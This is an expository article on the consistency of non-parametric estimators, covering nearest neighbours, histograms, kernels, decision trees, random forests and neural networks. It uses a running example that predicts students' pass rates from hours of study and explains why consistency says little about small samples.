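# Consistency of non-parametric estimators, and why it guarantees little for small or dispersed samples

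## What does it mean for an estimator to be consistent?

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample of observations into an estimate. The estimate may be a single number, such as an average income, or a function, such as a formula that predicts income from age. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the truth as the number of observations, written n, grows without limit. In the encyclopedia article *Large Sample Properties*, Paul W. Wilson calls this the most fundamental property an estimator can have, but also a minimal one, because it describes only what happens in the limit.

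Consistency matters most for flexible methods, which assume almost nothing about the form of the relationship they fit. Many of them, including nearest-neighbour methods, histograms and some neural networks, are consistent under nearly every distribution the data could have. This is a strong result about samples that grow without limit, but it is much less clear how useful it is to someone with four hundred observations.

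### Predicting a pass from hours of study

*A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) has a small example that can illustrate most of the definitions. A teacher wants to predict whether a student will pass a course and knows only how many hours the student studies per week. Let X be the hours and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 for a pass and Y = 0 for a fail. Suppose that a student who studies x hours passes with probability x/(5 + x), so someone who studies five hours passes half the time and someone who studies fifteen passes three times in four. Suppose also that students' hours are spread evenly from 0 to 20. These two assumptions determine the distribution of the pair (X, Y), that is, how often each combination of hours and outcome occurs.

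A teacher who knew the distribution would make the fewest errors by predicting a pass for students who study more than five hours and a fail for those who study less. This rule still errs because hours of study do not fully determine the outcome. A quarter of students who study fifteen hours fail, for example, and X does not show which ones. Averaged over all students, the rule's error rate is about 0.306. This is the Bayes risk, the lowest expected error that any predictor could reach even with full knowledge of the distribution. It does not depend on the prediction method, but it does depend on how much the students differ. Devroye and colleagues imagine an army school that forces every student to study exactly the break-even number of hours. The Bayes risk there is one half, so no rule can predict better than a coin toss.

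Real teachers do not know the distribution and have only a sample, the hours and outcomes of n past students. The theory assumes that these students are independent draws from the same distribution as future students. Devroye and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption indeed", and everything below depends on it. An estimator takes the sample and returns a classifier, a function from hours to a predicted outcome. Lₙ is the probability that the classifier built from n students errs on a new one. It is random because a different sample of n students would have produced a different classifier. The excess risk is the expected value of Lₙ minus the Bayes risk, L*. It is the part of the error that a better method or more data could remove.

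### Weak, strong and universal consistency

Wilson gives the usual definition for an estimator of a number θ. The estimator is weakly consistent if, for every margin ε > 0, the probability that the estimate lies within ε of θ tends to 1 as the sample size n grows. When the target is the best classifier, a method is consistent for a given distribution if the expected value of its error Lₙ tends to L*, the error of the best classifier.

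Devroye and colleagues point out that for classifiers, convergence in expectation and convergence in probability are equivalent, because Lₙ always lies between L* and 1. The average of the excess Lₙ − L* is at most ε plus the probability that the excess is above ε, so the average is small if ε and that probability are both small. Conversely, if the average excess is tiny, excesses above ε must be rare, or they would pull the average up. The argument depends on the upper bound of 1. Squared error has no upper bound, so a very rare but enormous miss can keep it from converging in expectation even when it converges in probability.

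Strong consistency is convergence with probability one. For almost any endless sequence of students, if the classifier is refitted as each one arrives, Lₙ converges to L*. Weak consistency requires only that the expected error converge to L*. Suppose a consistent method has a fault that makes it, with probability 1/n at each sample size n, ignore the data and predict a fail for everyone. The fault's effect on the expected error vanishes as n grows, so the method is still weakly consistent. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so if the faults at different sample sizes are independent, a teacher who kept adding students would keep running into the fault, and the method is therefore not strongly consistent. The difference seldom matters in practice because, as Devroye and colleagues report, the two kinds of consistency coincide for most well-behaved methods.

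Both definitions concern one distribution at a time. A method is universally consistent if it is consistent under every distribution of (X, Y). In regression, the usual requirement covers only outcomes whose second moment (average square) is finite. Devroye and colleagues prefer the universal version because a teacher may have no way to verify a condition on the distribution. Nobody knew whether a universally consistent classifier existed until 1977, when Charles Stone proved that the nearest-neighbour vote is one, provided that the number of voting neighbours grows at a suitable pace. Even for a universally consistent method, the limit and the speed of convergence depend on the distribution. No sample size suffices for all distributions, and at any fixed n the error can still be arbitrarily bad.

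### Zero until a trillion

An estimator of a population mean could return zero whenever the sample has fewer than a trillion observations, and the sample average otherwise.

This estimator is consistent because it equals the sample average once n exceeds a trillion, and a limit as n goes to infinity doesn't depend on any finite number of initial terms. Similarly, if a universally consistent classification method is changed to predict that every student fails until the sample reaches a trillion students, which is more people than have ever lived, it remains universally consistent.

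The example with the switch at 10 to the power 1,000 comes from *On Rereading R. A. Fisher* (Savage, 1976). Savage used it to explain a complaint by Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had introduced the term consistency half a century earlier. Fisher came to feel, as Savage puts it, that asymptotic considerations "lack a uniformity of control necessary for practical conclusions".

Fisher's own definition of consistency did not involve a limit. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) called a statistic consistent if it equals the required parameter when calculated from the whole population. He described this as the common-sense criterion and remarked that it was often the only test people applied. His example was the standard deviation of normally distributed measurements, which can be calculated from either the average absolute deviation, suitably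 scaled, or the average squared deviation. Both formulas give the right answer for the whole population, so both are consistent, even though the one using absolute deviations needs about 14 per cent more observations for the same precision.

Statisticians now call Fisher's version Fisher consistency. Savage makes it precise by treating the estimator as a fixed function of a distribution, applied to the distribution of values in the sample. As n grows, the sample's distribution approaches the population's, so ordinary consistency usually follows. This definition excludes the zero-until-a-trillion estimator, which depends on n as well as on the proportions in the sample. That seems an advantage, but the definition also excludes the everyday estimate of variance, which depends on n because it divides by n − 1. It does not cover time series or any other data that are not repeated draws from one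 distribution, and the limit definition is the one that prevailed.

Consistency is a property of a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size, but a person with a particular dataset uses only one of them. Devroye and colleagues call a single function a "classifier" and the whole sequence a "rule".

### Parametric and non-parametric

A parametric model has a fixed form and a fixed, finite number of parameters, whose values are estimated from the data. A straight line has two, its slope and its intercept. A non-parametric method lets its complexity grow with the sample, so it can approximate almost any form. The modern statistical use of "parameter" also goes back to Fisher's 1922 paper, where the word occurs 57 times by the count in *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*.

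*Why Nonparametric Statistics?*, a section of an online textbook, describes the choice between parametric and nonparametric methods as a trade-off between efficiency and generality. Its example is the exponential distribution, a one-parameter family often used to model waiting times. We can estimate the probability that a wait lasts x minutes or less by fitting an exponential curve, which requires only the average wait, or by counting the proportion of waits in the sample that were that short. If waits are exponentially distributed, the fitted curve has the smaller error at every x. If they follow a slightly different distribution, the fitted curve is biased, but counting works as well as before.

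Suppose each wait consists of two independent exponential stages with a mean of one minute each. The true probability of a wait under half a minute is then 0.09. The estimate from a fitted exponential converges to 0.22 as the sample grows, so its bias approaches 0.13. The exponential model is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true distribution.

The boundary between parametric and non-parametric methods is not sharp, and statisticians draw it in different places. Gregory (2025) begins a university course on non-parametric statistics with two definitions. Erich Lehmann's, from 1975, is based on weak assumptions. Larry Wasserman's, from 2006, adds that this "usually" means infinite-dimensional models, which no finite list of numbers can describe. *Consistency and nonparametric algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2026) instead defines an algorithm as non-parametric if the risk of the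 best predictor it could return from any sample of size n approaches the Bayes risk as n grows.

A cubic spline, which is a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at chosen points, can be parametric or non-parametric. With three joints it has seven coefficients, and most people would call it parametric. With fifty joints it has fifty-four, and it can follow nearly any curve that hours of study are likely to produce. The fifty-joint method is non-parametric if the teacher plans to add joints as more students arrive, and parametric if the number will stay at fifty. The curve for this year's students is the same either way, so the label depends on the teacher's plan for future samples.

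A regression with five thousand coefficients is also technically parametric. With three hundred observations, it can usually fit every one exactly, including the noise. Classical results about parametric models offer little assurance here, because they assume far more observations than parameters. Savage cites a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott to show what can go wrong when that assumption fails. In the best-known version of their problem, a laboratory measures each of many objects twice to estimate the variance of its instrument's errors. Each object has its own unknown true value, so the number of parameters grows with the number of observations. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values under which the data are most probable, then converges to half the true variance, so the estimate is inconsistent even though the model's form is correct.

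### Approximation error and estimation error

Excess risk has two sources. Suppose a method picks its classifier from some class C, for instance by taking the member that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Write L(C) for the error of the best classifier in the class. Then

Lₙ − L* = (Lₙ − L(C)) + (L(C) − L*).

The approximation error, L(C) − L*, remains because the best member of the class differs from the truth. The estimation error, Lₙ − L(C), arises because the method must find that best member from a finite sample.

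In the student example, if C contains only two classifiers, "everybody passes" and "everybody fails", the better one errs 40.2 per cent of the time, because about 59.8 per cent of students pass. The Bayes risk is 30.6 per cent, so the approximation error is nearly 10 percentage points. The teacher picks the classifier that matches the more common outcome in the sample. With one past student, the teacher picks the worse classifier often enough that the estimation error averages about 8 points. With 101 students, it averages less than half a point. The approximation error stays at nearly 10 points however large the sample is.

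Unless a fixed class of classifiers contains the best classifier, its approximation error remains however much data is collected. For these students, the class of cut-offs ("predict a pass above t hours") contains it. Devroye and colleagues give a second example, in which the teacher knows each student's television hours and daily beers. The best classifier is a straight line in those two measurements, which they call "a sheer coincidence". If the outcome depended on the square of the beers instead, even the best straight line would do worse than the best classifier, however many students the teacher observed.

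Wilson concludes that there is typically no reason to use an inconsistent estimator. Cesa-Bianchi notes that people may prefer one in practice, since its expected error can be lower when the sample is small. Wilson's advice suits someone who can always collect more data. A teacher who has only thirty students and can't collect more data might accept a few points of permanent approximation error to keep the estimation error small.

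Enlarging the class does not solve the problem by itself. If C contains every possible function of hours, the approximation error is zero, but one of those functions overfits by memorising the sample. It predicts each past student's outcome at that student's exact hours and a fail everywhere else, so it makes no mistakes on the sample. But if the teacher measures hours finely enough, no new student matches an old one. The classifier then predicts that every new student fails, which is wrong 59.8 per cent of the time at every n.

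Sensible methods can also be inconsistent. The one-nearest-neighbour method predicts that each new student will have the same outcome as the past student whose hours were closest. It is non-parametric by Cesa-Bianchi's definition, but each prediction depends on one past student's outcome, which is partly luck, however many past students there are. For the students in this example, its error tends to 40.5 per cent as the sample grows, slightly higher than the error from predicting that everyone passes.

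A universally consistent method must therefore let its class grow without bound, so that the approximation error vanishes, but slowly enough that the estimation error vanishes too. Cesa-Bianchi writes that a decision tree, which predicts by repeatedly splitting the range of the measurements, "must grow unboundedly but not too fast".

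## How can a method that assumes almost no form be consistent?

A teacher who has no idea how study hours relate to passing can still predict whether a student who studies eight hours will pass by looking at past students who studied about eight hours. As the sample grows, the teacher can consult more students whose hours are also closer to eight. Consulting more students reduces the effect of chance, and consulting closer ones reduces the error from using students unlike the new one. Statisticians call this local averaging, and Stone's 1977 proof that universally consistent methods exist is about local averages.

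### Three ways to average nearby observations

Write η(x) for the probability that a student who studies x hours passes. If the teacher has d measurements on each student instead of one, x is a point in d-dimensional space. A local averaging method estimates η(x) by a weighted average of past outcomes,

η̂(x) = W₁(x)Y₁ + … + Wₙ(x)Yₙ.

The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and depend on the past students' hours but not on their outcomes. The classifier predicts a pass if η̂(x) is above one half. If Y is a number, such as an exam mark, the average is itself the prediction.

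The standard methods differ only in their weights:

- The k-nearest-neighbour estimate sets Wᵢ(x) = 1/k if Xᵢ is among the k observations closest to x, and 0 otherwise.
- The histogram estimate divides the space into cubes of side h. It sets Wᵢ(x) = 1/N(x) if Xᵢ lies in the same cube as x, where N(x) is the number of observations in that cube, and 0 otherwise.
- The kernel estimate sets Wᵢ(x) = K((x − Xᵢ)/h) / Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ)/h), where K is a function that usually falls as its argument moves away from zero. The number h is the bandwidth.

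The simplest kernel equals 1 up to distance one and 0 beyond it, so the estimate averages over all students within h of x. Devroye and colleagues present this as a fix for the histogram, which is less accurate near the edge of a cube than in the middle. Smoother kernels also give closer students more weight.

A good estimate of η is enough for good classification, because the excess risk is at most twice the average distance between η̂ and η. Suppose η(x) = 0.8. Predicting a fail at x is wrong 80 per cent of the time instead of 20, which raises the probability of error by 0.6. But the classifier predicts a fail only if η̂(x) is one half or less, so the estimate must be off by at least 0.3, which is half that increase.

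### Stone's theorem

Let X be the hours of a new student. Stone proved that a local averaging classifier is universally consistent if its weights meet three conditions, whatever the distribution of X:

1. For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight on observations farther than a from X tends to 0.
2. The expected value of the largest single weight tends to 0.
3. There is a constant c such that E[Σ Wᵢ(X) f(Xᵢ)] ≤ c E[f(X)] for every non-negative function f with a finite mean.

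The condition on distance keeps students unlike the new one from distorting the estimate, and the condition on the largest weight keeps the estimate from depending on one student's luck. If f equals 1 for some rare kind of student and 0 for everyone else, the inequality with c limits the average weight on such students to c times their share of the population, so a few unusual students cannot dominate the predictions.

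The proof splits the estimate's error into two parts, one from luck in past students' outcomes and one from differences between their hours and the new student's. The first part is the change in the estimate when each outcome in the average is replaced by that student's pass probability, η(Xᵢ). Because the outcomes are independent, the expected square of this change is at most the expected sum of the squared weights. That sum is at most the expected largest weight, which tends to zero as the sample grows. The second part is the gap between η at the new student's hours and the weighted average of η over the neighbours. If η is continuous, this gap also tends to zero, because nearly all the weight is on students with nearly the same hours.

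A universal result must also cover discontinuous η. The proof uses a result from analysis that, for any η and any distribution of X, some continuous function is as close to η on average as we like. It replaces η with that function. The error from this replacement is small for a new student, and the inequality with c keeps it small for the neighbours too. Local averaging therefore needs no assumption about form, because every function is almost continuous in this average sense. How close the neighbours must be before continuity helps depends on η, and the theorem puts no limit on that.

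For nearest neighbours, we can prove the inequality with c geometrically. With two measurements per student, we can divide the plane around the new student into six wedges of 60 degrees. If two past students are in the same wedge, the one farther from the new student is closer to the other past student than to the new one. The new student can therefore be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k past students per wedge, or 6k in all. New and past students come from the same distribution, so we can swap their roles, which shows that c = 6 is large enough. With d measurements, the argument needs at least 2 to the power d cones instead of wedges, which is over a million for twenty measurements, but the limit is the same however large c is.

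The result also holds for numerical outcomes. According to *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994), Stone was the first to point out that some estimates converge in average absolute error for every distribution in which the outcome's absolute value has a finite mean. These include nearest-neighbour and histogram estimates.

### What the conditions require of k and h

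In the k-nearest-neighbour method the largest weight is 1/k, so k must go to infinity. The condition on distance requires k/n to go to zero. The kth nearest neighbour is more than a distance a from x only if fewer than k of the n observations lie within a of x, so that their share of the sample is below k/n. As n grows, this share approaches the probability of landing within a of x, which is positive wherever students occur. If k/n goes to zero, it eventually stays below that probability, and the kth neighbour is then within a of x.

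For the histogram, h must go to zero so that students in the same cube are alike. The number of cubes in a bounded region is proportional to 1/hᵈ, so the average number of past students per cube is proportional to nhᵈ, and this must go to infinity. Some cubes will still be nearly empty, but new students seldom land in them. Devroye and colleagues show that with m cubes, the probability that a new student lands in a cube with M or fewer past students is at most (2M + 4)m/n, whatever the distribution.

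Kernel estimates need the same two conditions on h. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980), in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, extended Stone's universal result from nearest neighbours to kernels, which they call windows. Devroye and colleagues present a later, stronger theorem for classification by Devroye and Adam Krzyżak. For a wide class of kernels, the probability that the excess risk is above ε is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(32ρ²)), where ρ depends only on the kernel and the dimension. The bound holds only once n passes a threshold that depends on the distribution, so it is not a guarantee for a given sample size.

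The conditions put few limits on k and h. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies them, and so does setting k to the smaller of n and a thousand times the square root of n. Under the second rule, a teacher would average over every past student until the sample passed a million. Devroye and colleagues warn that their kernel theorem is "of no help whatsoever regarding the choice of K or h".

### Choosing k for a hundred students

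Suppose the teacher has 100 past students, who studied for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 19.9 hours. As before, a student who studies x hours passes with probability x/(5 + x). A new student studies 20 hours, so the true pass probability is 80 per cent. All the past students studied less than that and were less likely to pass, so the estimate is too low on average. This average error is the bias. The estimate also varies with which students happen to pass, and its standard deviation measures this variation. The typical error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation. All errors are in percentage points.

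| k | Hours of the neighbours | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | −0.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 18 to 20 | −0.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 12 to 20 | −4.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 0 to 20 | −20.2 | 4.5 | 20.7 |

The best k here is about 40, which is 40 per cent of the sample. With 1,000 students spaced evenly over the same range, the best k rises to about 200 but is only 20 per cent of the sample, and the typical error falls to 3.4 points.

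With 1,000 students, the typical error would be 6.4 points if the teacher kept k at 40. More data would never bring it below 6.3, because the average of forty outcomes always varies that much. Keeping k at 40 per cent of the sample instead would give a typical error of 4.6 points, which would never fall below 4.1 because the neighbours would still include students who studied only twelve hours.

We could calculate the best k only because we know the true curve, which the teacher does not know. The best k is also different at other hours.

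Predicting a pass or a fail is easier than estimating a probability. With k = 100, the estimate is 20 points too low on average but still above one half in about 98 samples out of 100, so the teacher nearly always makes the right prediction for this student. Devroye and colleagues prove more generally that if an estimate of η is consistent, the excess risk of the classifier built on it shrinks faster than the estimate's root-mean-square error.

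### Why one neighbour is not enough

With k = 1, the prediction is a single neighbour's outcome, so chance variation in that outcome is not averaged out. In a large sample, the nearest neighbour has almost the same hours as the new student, so their two outcomes are like independent draws with the same pass probability η(x). The prediction is wrong if the draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). The limiting error is the average of this probability over all students.

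Suppose the rarer label has a 10 per cent chance at every x. The best predictor always chooses the more common label, so the Bayes risk is 10 per cent. Copying the label of the single nearest neighbour gives an error rate of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent. Because the chance is the same everywhere, the distance to the neighbour doesn't affect the error, which is 18 per cent whether there are ten observations or ten million.

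Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that the limiting error for one neighbour is at most 2L*(1 − L*), where L* is the Bayes risk, so it is never more than twice the Bayes risk. They assumed some continuity, an assumption that Stone's work made unnecessary. The limiting error in the 10 per cent example equals their bound.

A larger fixed k lowers the limiting error, but not to the Bayes risk. In the same example the error is 12.2 per cent with three neighbours, 10.7 with five and 10.1 with nine. Cesa-Bianchi writes that the method is "not known to be consistent" for any fixed k, but Devroye and colleagues give an exact formula for the limit, which shows that for every fixed k the limiting error is above the Bayes risk unless η(x) is 0, one half or 1 for practically every x.

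One neighbour is enough if the Bayes risk is zero, even for very strange distributions. Devroye and colleagues describe one in which X is, half the time, a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and otherwise a fraction from an endless list of all the fractions in that range. The first fraction on the list has probability 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Y is 1 if X is a fraction and 0 if it is not. The error of the nearest-neighbour method goes to zero even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500 numbers that are not fractions, but only nine or ten different fractions on average, because the common ones keep recurring. If a new X is a fraction, it has usually appeared in the sample already, so its nearest neighbour is an identical value. If it is not a fraction, its nearest neighbour is usually one of the 500.

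### A tree that keeps cutting in the wrong place

A decision tree is also a local method, since it predicts by majority vote within each region it has cut out. A greedy tree grows by making the single cut that most reduces the error at each step. Devroye and colleagues constructed an example in which such a tree can grow forever without becoming consistent.

In the example, each observation has two measurements and falls in one of two squares. The light square holds a small share of the observations, say 10 per cent, and the heavy square holds the rest. The heavy square lies above and to the right of the light one, so they touch only at a corner. The heavy square is a two-by-two checkerboard, with label 1 in two diagonally opposite quarters and label 0 in the other two. The light square is divided into vertical stripes with alternating labels, and after the second stripe each is half as wide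 as the one before. Position alone determines the label, so the Bayes risk is zero.

With no cuts, the error is 50 per cent. Any single vertical or horizontal cut through the checkerboard leaves equal amounts of both labels on each side, so it doesn't lower the error. Cutting off the first stripe of the light square lowers the error to 47.5 per cent, and cutting off the second lowers it to 46.25. There is always another stripe to cut, so the error keeps approaching 45 per cent but never goes below it. Three cuts through the middle of the checkerboard, one vertical and then one horizontal on each side, would lower the error to 5 per cent. But the greedy method never makes the vertical cut, which has to come first and doesn't lower the error by itself.

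The method fails in this example because its regions in the heavy square never shrink. Neither a lack of data nor a lack of flexibility explains the failure, since the method chooses each cut using the true error and trees of this kind can approximate any pattern.

Cesa-Bianchi states that a greedy tree is consistent if the diameter of every region goes to zero and the number of observations in it goes to infinity. Devroye and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough when the regions are drawn without using the outcomes. Greedy trees use the outcomes to choose their cuts, so they can fail in other ways. For any set of passes and fails plotted on a plane, some straight line splits both groups in half. A tree that always cut along such lines would have the same majority in every region, so it would make the same prediction for everyone.

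A different criterion for choosing cuts can avoid the checkerboard trap. Under the widely used Gini criterion, the best cut minimizes the sum of N₀N₁/(N₀ + N₁) over the regions, where N₀ and N₁ are the counts of the two labels in a region. In a checkerboard with 100 observations of each label, this sum is 50 before a cut through the middle and 25 + 25 afterwards, so there is no gain. Devroye and colleagues propose summing N₀N₁ instead, and the same cut then lowers the total from 10,000 to 5,000. They prove that this criterion gives a consistent tree for a single measurement, with a suitable stopping rule, and say that it extends to several measurements if the cuts are forced to alternate in direction.

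### What is proved for random forests

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Each tree uses a random resample of the data, and each cut uses a variable from a random subset. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 and it quickly became popular, but its consistency was hard to prove because the cuts depend on the outcomes in a complicated way.

Early results therefore concerned simplified forests. In 2004, Breiman analysed one that did no resampling and cut the relevant variables at their midpoints. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that this forest reduces to a kind of nearest-neighbour method, for which the conditions for consistency hold. In *Consistency of Random Forests and Other Averaging Classifiers*, Biau, Devroye and Lugosi (2008) proved that several methods that average randomised classifiers are universally consistent, and showed that some popular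 classifiers, including one Breiman had suggested, are not. *Narrowing the Gap* (2013) still described the consistency of Breiman's original algorithm as an open question.

Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015), in *Consistency of Random Forests*, gave what they believed to be the first consistency proof for the original algorithm, changed only so that each tree uses a subsample drawn without replacement. The proof applies only when the variables are independent and uniformly distributed, the noise is Gaussian, and the true function is additive, meaning a sum of continuous functions of one variable each. Additivity rules out the checkerboard, where the effect of one variable depends on the other. If an additive function varies within a region where the variables are uniform, some single cut always improves the fit.

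Their first theorem covers trees that stop growing early. If each tree uses a observations and has t leaves, the theorem requires a and t to go to infinity while t(log a)⁹/a goes to zero. Even with a single leaf, that ratio stays above 1 until a reaches about 25 trillion. The condition concerns only the limit, so it doesn't imply that forests need that much data, and for bounded noise the ninth power disappears. But the condition can't be used to choose the number of leaves for a sample of ordinary size.

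People usually grow the trees almost fully, to between one and five observations per leaf. A tree with one observation per leaf has the same weakness as a single nearest neighbour. Averaging can remove this weakness if the trees use different small subsamples, because the forest then spreads its weight over many observations. The second theorem of Scornet and colleagues covers this case, but it requires each subsample's share of the data to shrink to zero as n grows. Breiman's default of drawing n observations with replacement does not meet that requirement. The theorem also assumes a limit on how strongly individual outcomes influence where the cuts fall, and Scornet and colleagues write that they do not know whether this assumption holds in general.

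## Are neural networks consistent?

A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In the simplest network, M neurons receive the measurements x and the output is a weighted sum of their results:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_M σ(a_M·x + b_M).

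Here σ is the activation function, for instance the logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The M neurons form a hidden layer of width M. A deep network has several hidden layers, each feeding the next. Training means using the sample to choose the numbers a, b and c.

Researchers have proved that several kinds of neural network are universally consistent. None of the proofs covers networks as people usually train them.

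### A good network exists, but the sample has to reveal it

In 1989 several groups of mathematicians proved the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error, some network with one hidden layer approximates the function to within that margin across the whole region. Popular accounts sometimes treat this as proof that a network can learn anything.

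In the student example, a logistic neuron with a very large weight is practically a switch, off below some number of hours and on above it. A network of such neurons produces a staircase-shaped curve. The true pass probability, x/(5 + x), rises from 0 to 0.8 between 0 and 20 hours, so a staircase with three switches and four levels can stay within 10 percentage points of it, and one with 39 switches can stay within one point.

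The theorem guarantees that this 39-neuron network exists, but the teacher has to set its levels from data. Suppose the teacher has data on the hundred students from the previous section, who studied for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 hours and so on. The level just above five hours covers only two of them. Their pass rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and it typically misses the true probability by 35 points. This estimation error is much larger than the approximation error, which is one point.

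A network of fixed width is also a parametric model. With one measurement as input, a network of 39 neurons has 118 weights no matter how many students the teacher observes, so some approximation error usually remains however large n gets. A consistent method must therefore let the network grow with n, or start with an enormous network and constrain it in some other way.

### How fast the hidden layer may grow

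*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) outlines how a consistency proof works for a growing network. Suppose training always finds the network of width M with the smallest average squared error on the sample. For a network chosen in advance, the law of large numbers makes the sample error approach the true error. But training chooses the network because it did well on this sample, so its sample error is misleadingly low.

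The proof therefore needs a uniform law of large numbers, under which the sample error is close to the true error for every network of width M at once. One way to prove this law is to divide the infinitely many networks into finitely many groups whose members make nearly the same predictions, and apply the ordinary law to one member of each group. The uniform law ensures that the selected network is almost as good as the best one of its width. A wider hidden layer requires more groups, and therefore more observations. If M grows slowly enough with the sample size, the uniform law continues to hold, and universal approximation removes the remaining error.

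Halbert White published a proof of this kind for regression in 1990, with limits on both the network's width and the size of its weights. In 1993, András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi proved a result for classification: the network with one hidden layer that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample is universally consistent if M goes to infinity while M(log n)/n goes to zero.

The logarithm comes from counting the ways a network can label the n observations. If the neurons are switches, each one cuts the observations into two groups with a straight line, or with a flat surface if there are more than two measurements. The number of possible cuts grows only like a power of n. A network of M such neurons and an output can label the observations in at most (en)^(M(d+2)+1) ways, where d is the number of measurements. The logarithm of this number is roughly proportional to M log n. The chance that the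 sample error is badly wrong for any given labelling falls exponentially in n. If M log n is small compared with n, this fall outweighs the number of labellings.

A width equal to the square root of n meets the condition. This width is 20 neurons for 400 students and 1,000 for a million. Many other rules also meet the condition, and the theorem does not determine which one to use.

The 1993 result is convergence for each distribution separately. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) incorrectly describes it as convergence "uniformly over all possible distributions".

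In 1995 Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger extended the theory to regression and to estimating conditional medians. They limited both the width and the sum of the output weights, and let both limits grow slowly. Later work shows that limiting the weights can be enough. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-Parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, Yang and Zhou (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation function, max(z, 0). For functions that are not too smooth, the network with the smallest squared error among those within a weight limit converges at the best possible rate, provided only that it is wide enough.

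All of these theorems assume that someone finds the best-fitting network. The sample error can have many local minima as a function of the weights, and a procedure that moves downhill can stop at one that is not the lowest. Geman and colleagues acknowledged in 1992 that the search might be intractable. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) state in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* that nobody can compute these least-squares estimates in applications. The classical theorems are correct, but they describe an estimator that a teacher with a real sample can't use.

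### What gradient descent provably finds

In practice, people train networks by gradient descent or a variant of it. They start with random weights, calculate the direction in which the sample error falls fastest, change all the weights a little in that direction, and repeat. Drews and Kohler (2024), in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, proved that a network trained this way can be universally consistent for regression.

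The network consists of a huge number of small networks side by side. Each small network has at least two layers and at least 2d neurons in each layer except the last. The output is a weighted sum of the small networks' outputs. The weights in this sum start at zero, and the weights inside the small networks start at random values.

If hours of study is the only measurement, a small network needs two neurons in its first layer, one that can switch on above u hours and one that can switch on below v hours. A neuron in the next layer can switch on only if both are on, so its output is close to 1 between u and v and close to 0 elsewhere. A box in d dimensions has 2d sides, so it needs 2d first-layer neurons. The proof shows that if there are enough small networks, then with high probability they already include, by chance, an approximation of every box needed. Gradient descent then only has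 to set the height of each box, so the fitted function can imitate a histogram.

The inner weights hardly change during training. The effect of an inner weight on the error is proportional to the output weight of its small network, and all the output weights start at zero, so the first step doesn't change the inner weights. Later steps change them very little because training stops early. With the inner weights nearly fixed, the sample error is a bowl-shaped function of the output weights, and gradient descent easily finds its lowest point. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", as opposed to representation learning, in which training finds useful combinations of the inputs.

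The size of this network seems to contradict the 1993 theorem, which required the width to grow more slowly than n/log n. The number of small networks here must grow faster than nʳ, where r is the number of neurons per layer. For one measurement, r is at least 2, and n² small networks for 400 students would be 160,000, with eight weights each. For ten measurements, r is at least 20, and 400²⁰ is about 10⁵².

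The restraint comes instead from the initial input weights, which lie between −n^τ and n^τ, where τ is less than 1/(d + 1). This bound limits how fast a neuron can switch on, so, apart from logarithmic factors, no box can be narrower than about 1/n^τ. In a histogram with cubes of that side, the average number of observations per cube is proportional to n^(1 − τd), which goes to infinity. The range of the initial weights therefore plays the same role as the bandwidth h in the previous section.

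Consistency alone gives no rate of convergence, but Kohler (2025) proved one for a similar network in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*. If the true function has smoothness p, the expected squared error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−2p/(2p+d)), the best rate any method can achieve. This rate is slow when d, the number of measurements per observation, is large. Kohler also notes that the rate would be the same if training changed only the output weights and left all the others at their random starting values. So the theorem can't explain any advantage a network gains by learning its inner weights.

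### A network inspired by the theory

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, brought the theory closer to ordinary networks. They start with a standard deep network, randomly delete most of its connections before training, and adjust the step size during training. The error shrinks at the optimal rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

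They also simulated the method on a function of one variable and compared it with ordinary networks and with a smoothing spline, which fits a smooth curve by penalising bends. The ordinary networks used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. The table gives the median squared error over 50 simulated samples at the higher of two noise levels.

| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
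| Pruned network | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| Ordinary network, 1 hidden layer | 0.0199 | 0.0193 | 0.0178 |
| Ordinary network, 3 hidden layers | 0.0136 | 0.0067 | 0.0037 |
| Ordinary network, 5 hidden layers | 0.0146 | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |

With 100 observations, the pruned network did clearly better than the ordinary ones, though the spline did slightly better still. With 400 observations, all the methods were close except the network with one hidden layer, whose error had hardly fallen. Halving the noise made almost no difference to that network either. The obstacle was probably training, which stopped after at most 5,000 steps, since neither the sample size nor the noise seems to have been responsible. The universal approximation theorem applies to this network, and so do the classical consistency theorems if the network is allowed to grow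 with the sample and training finds the best fit.

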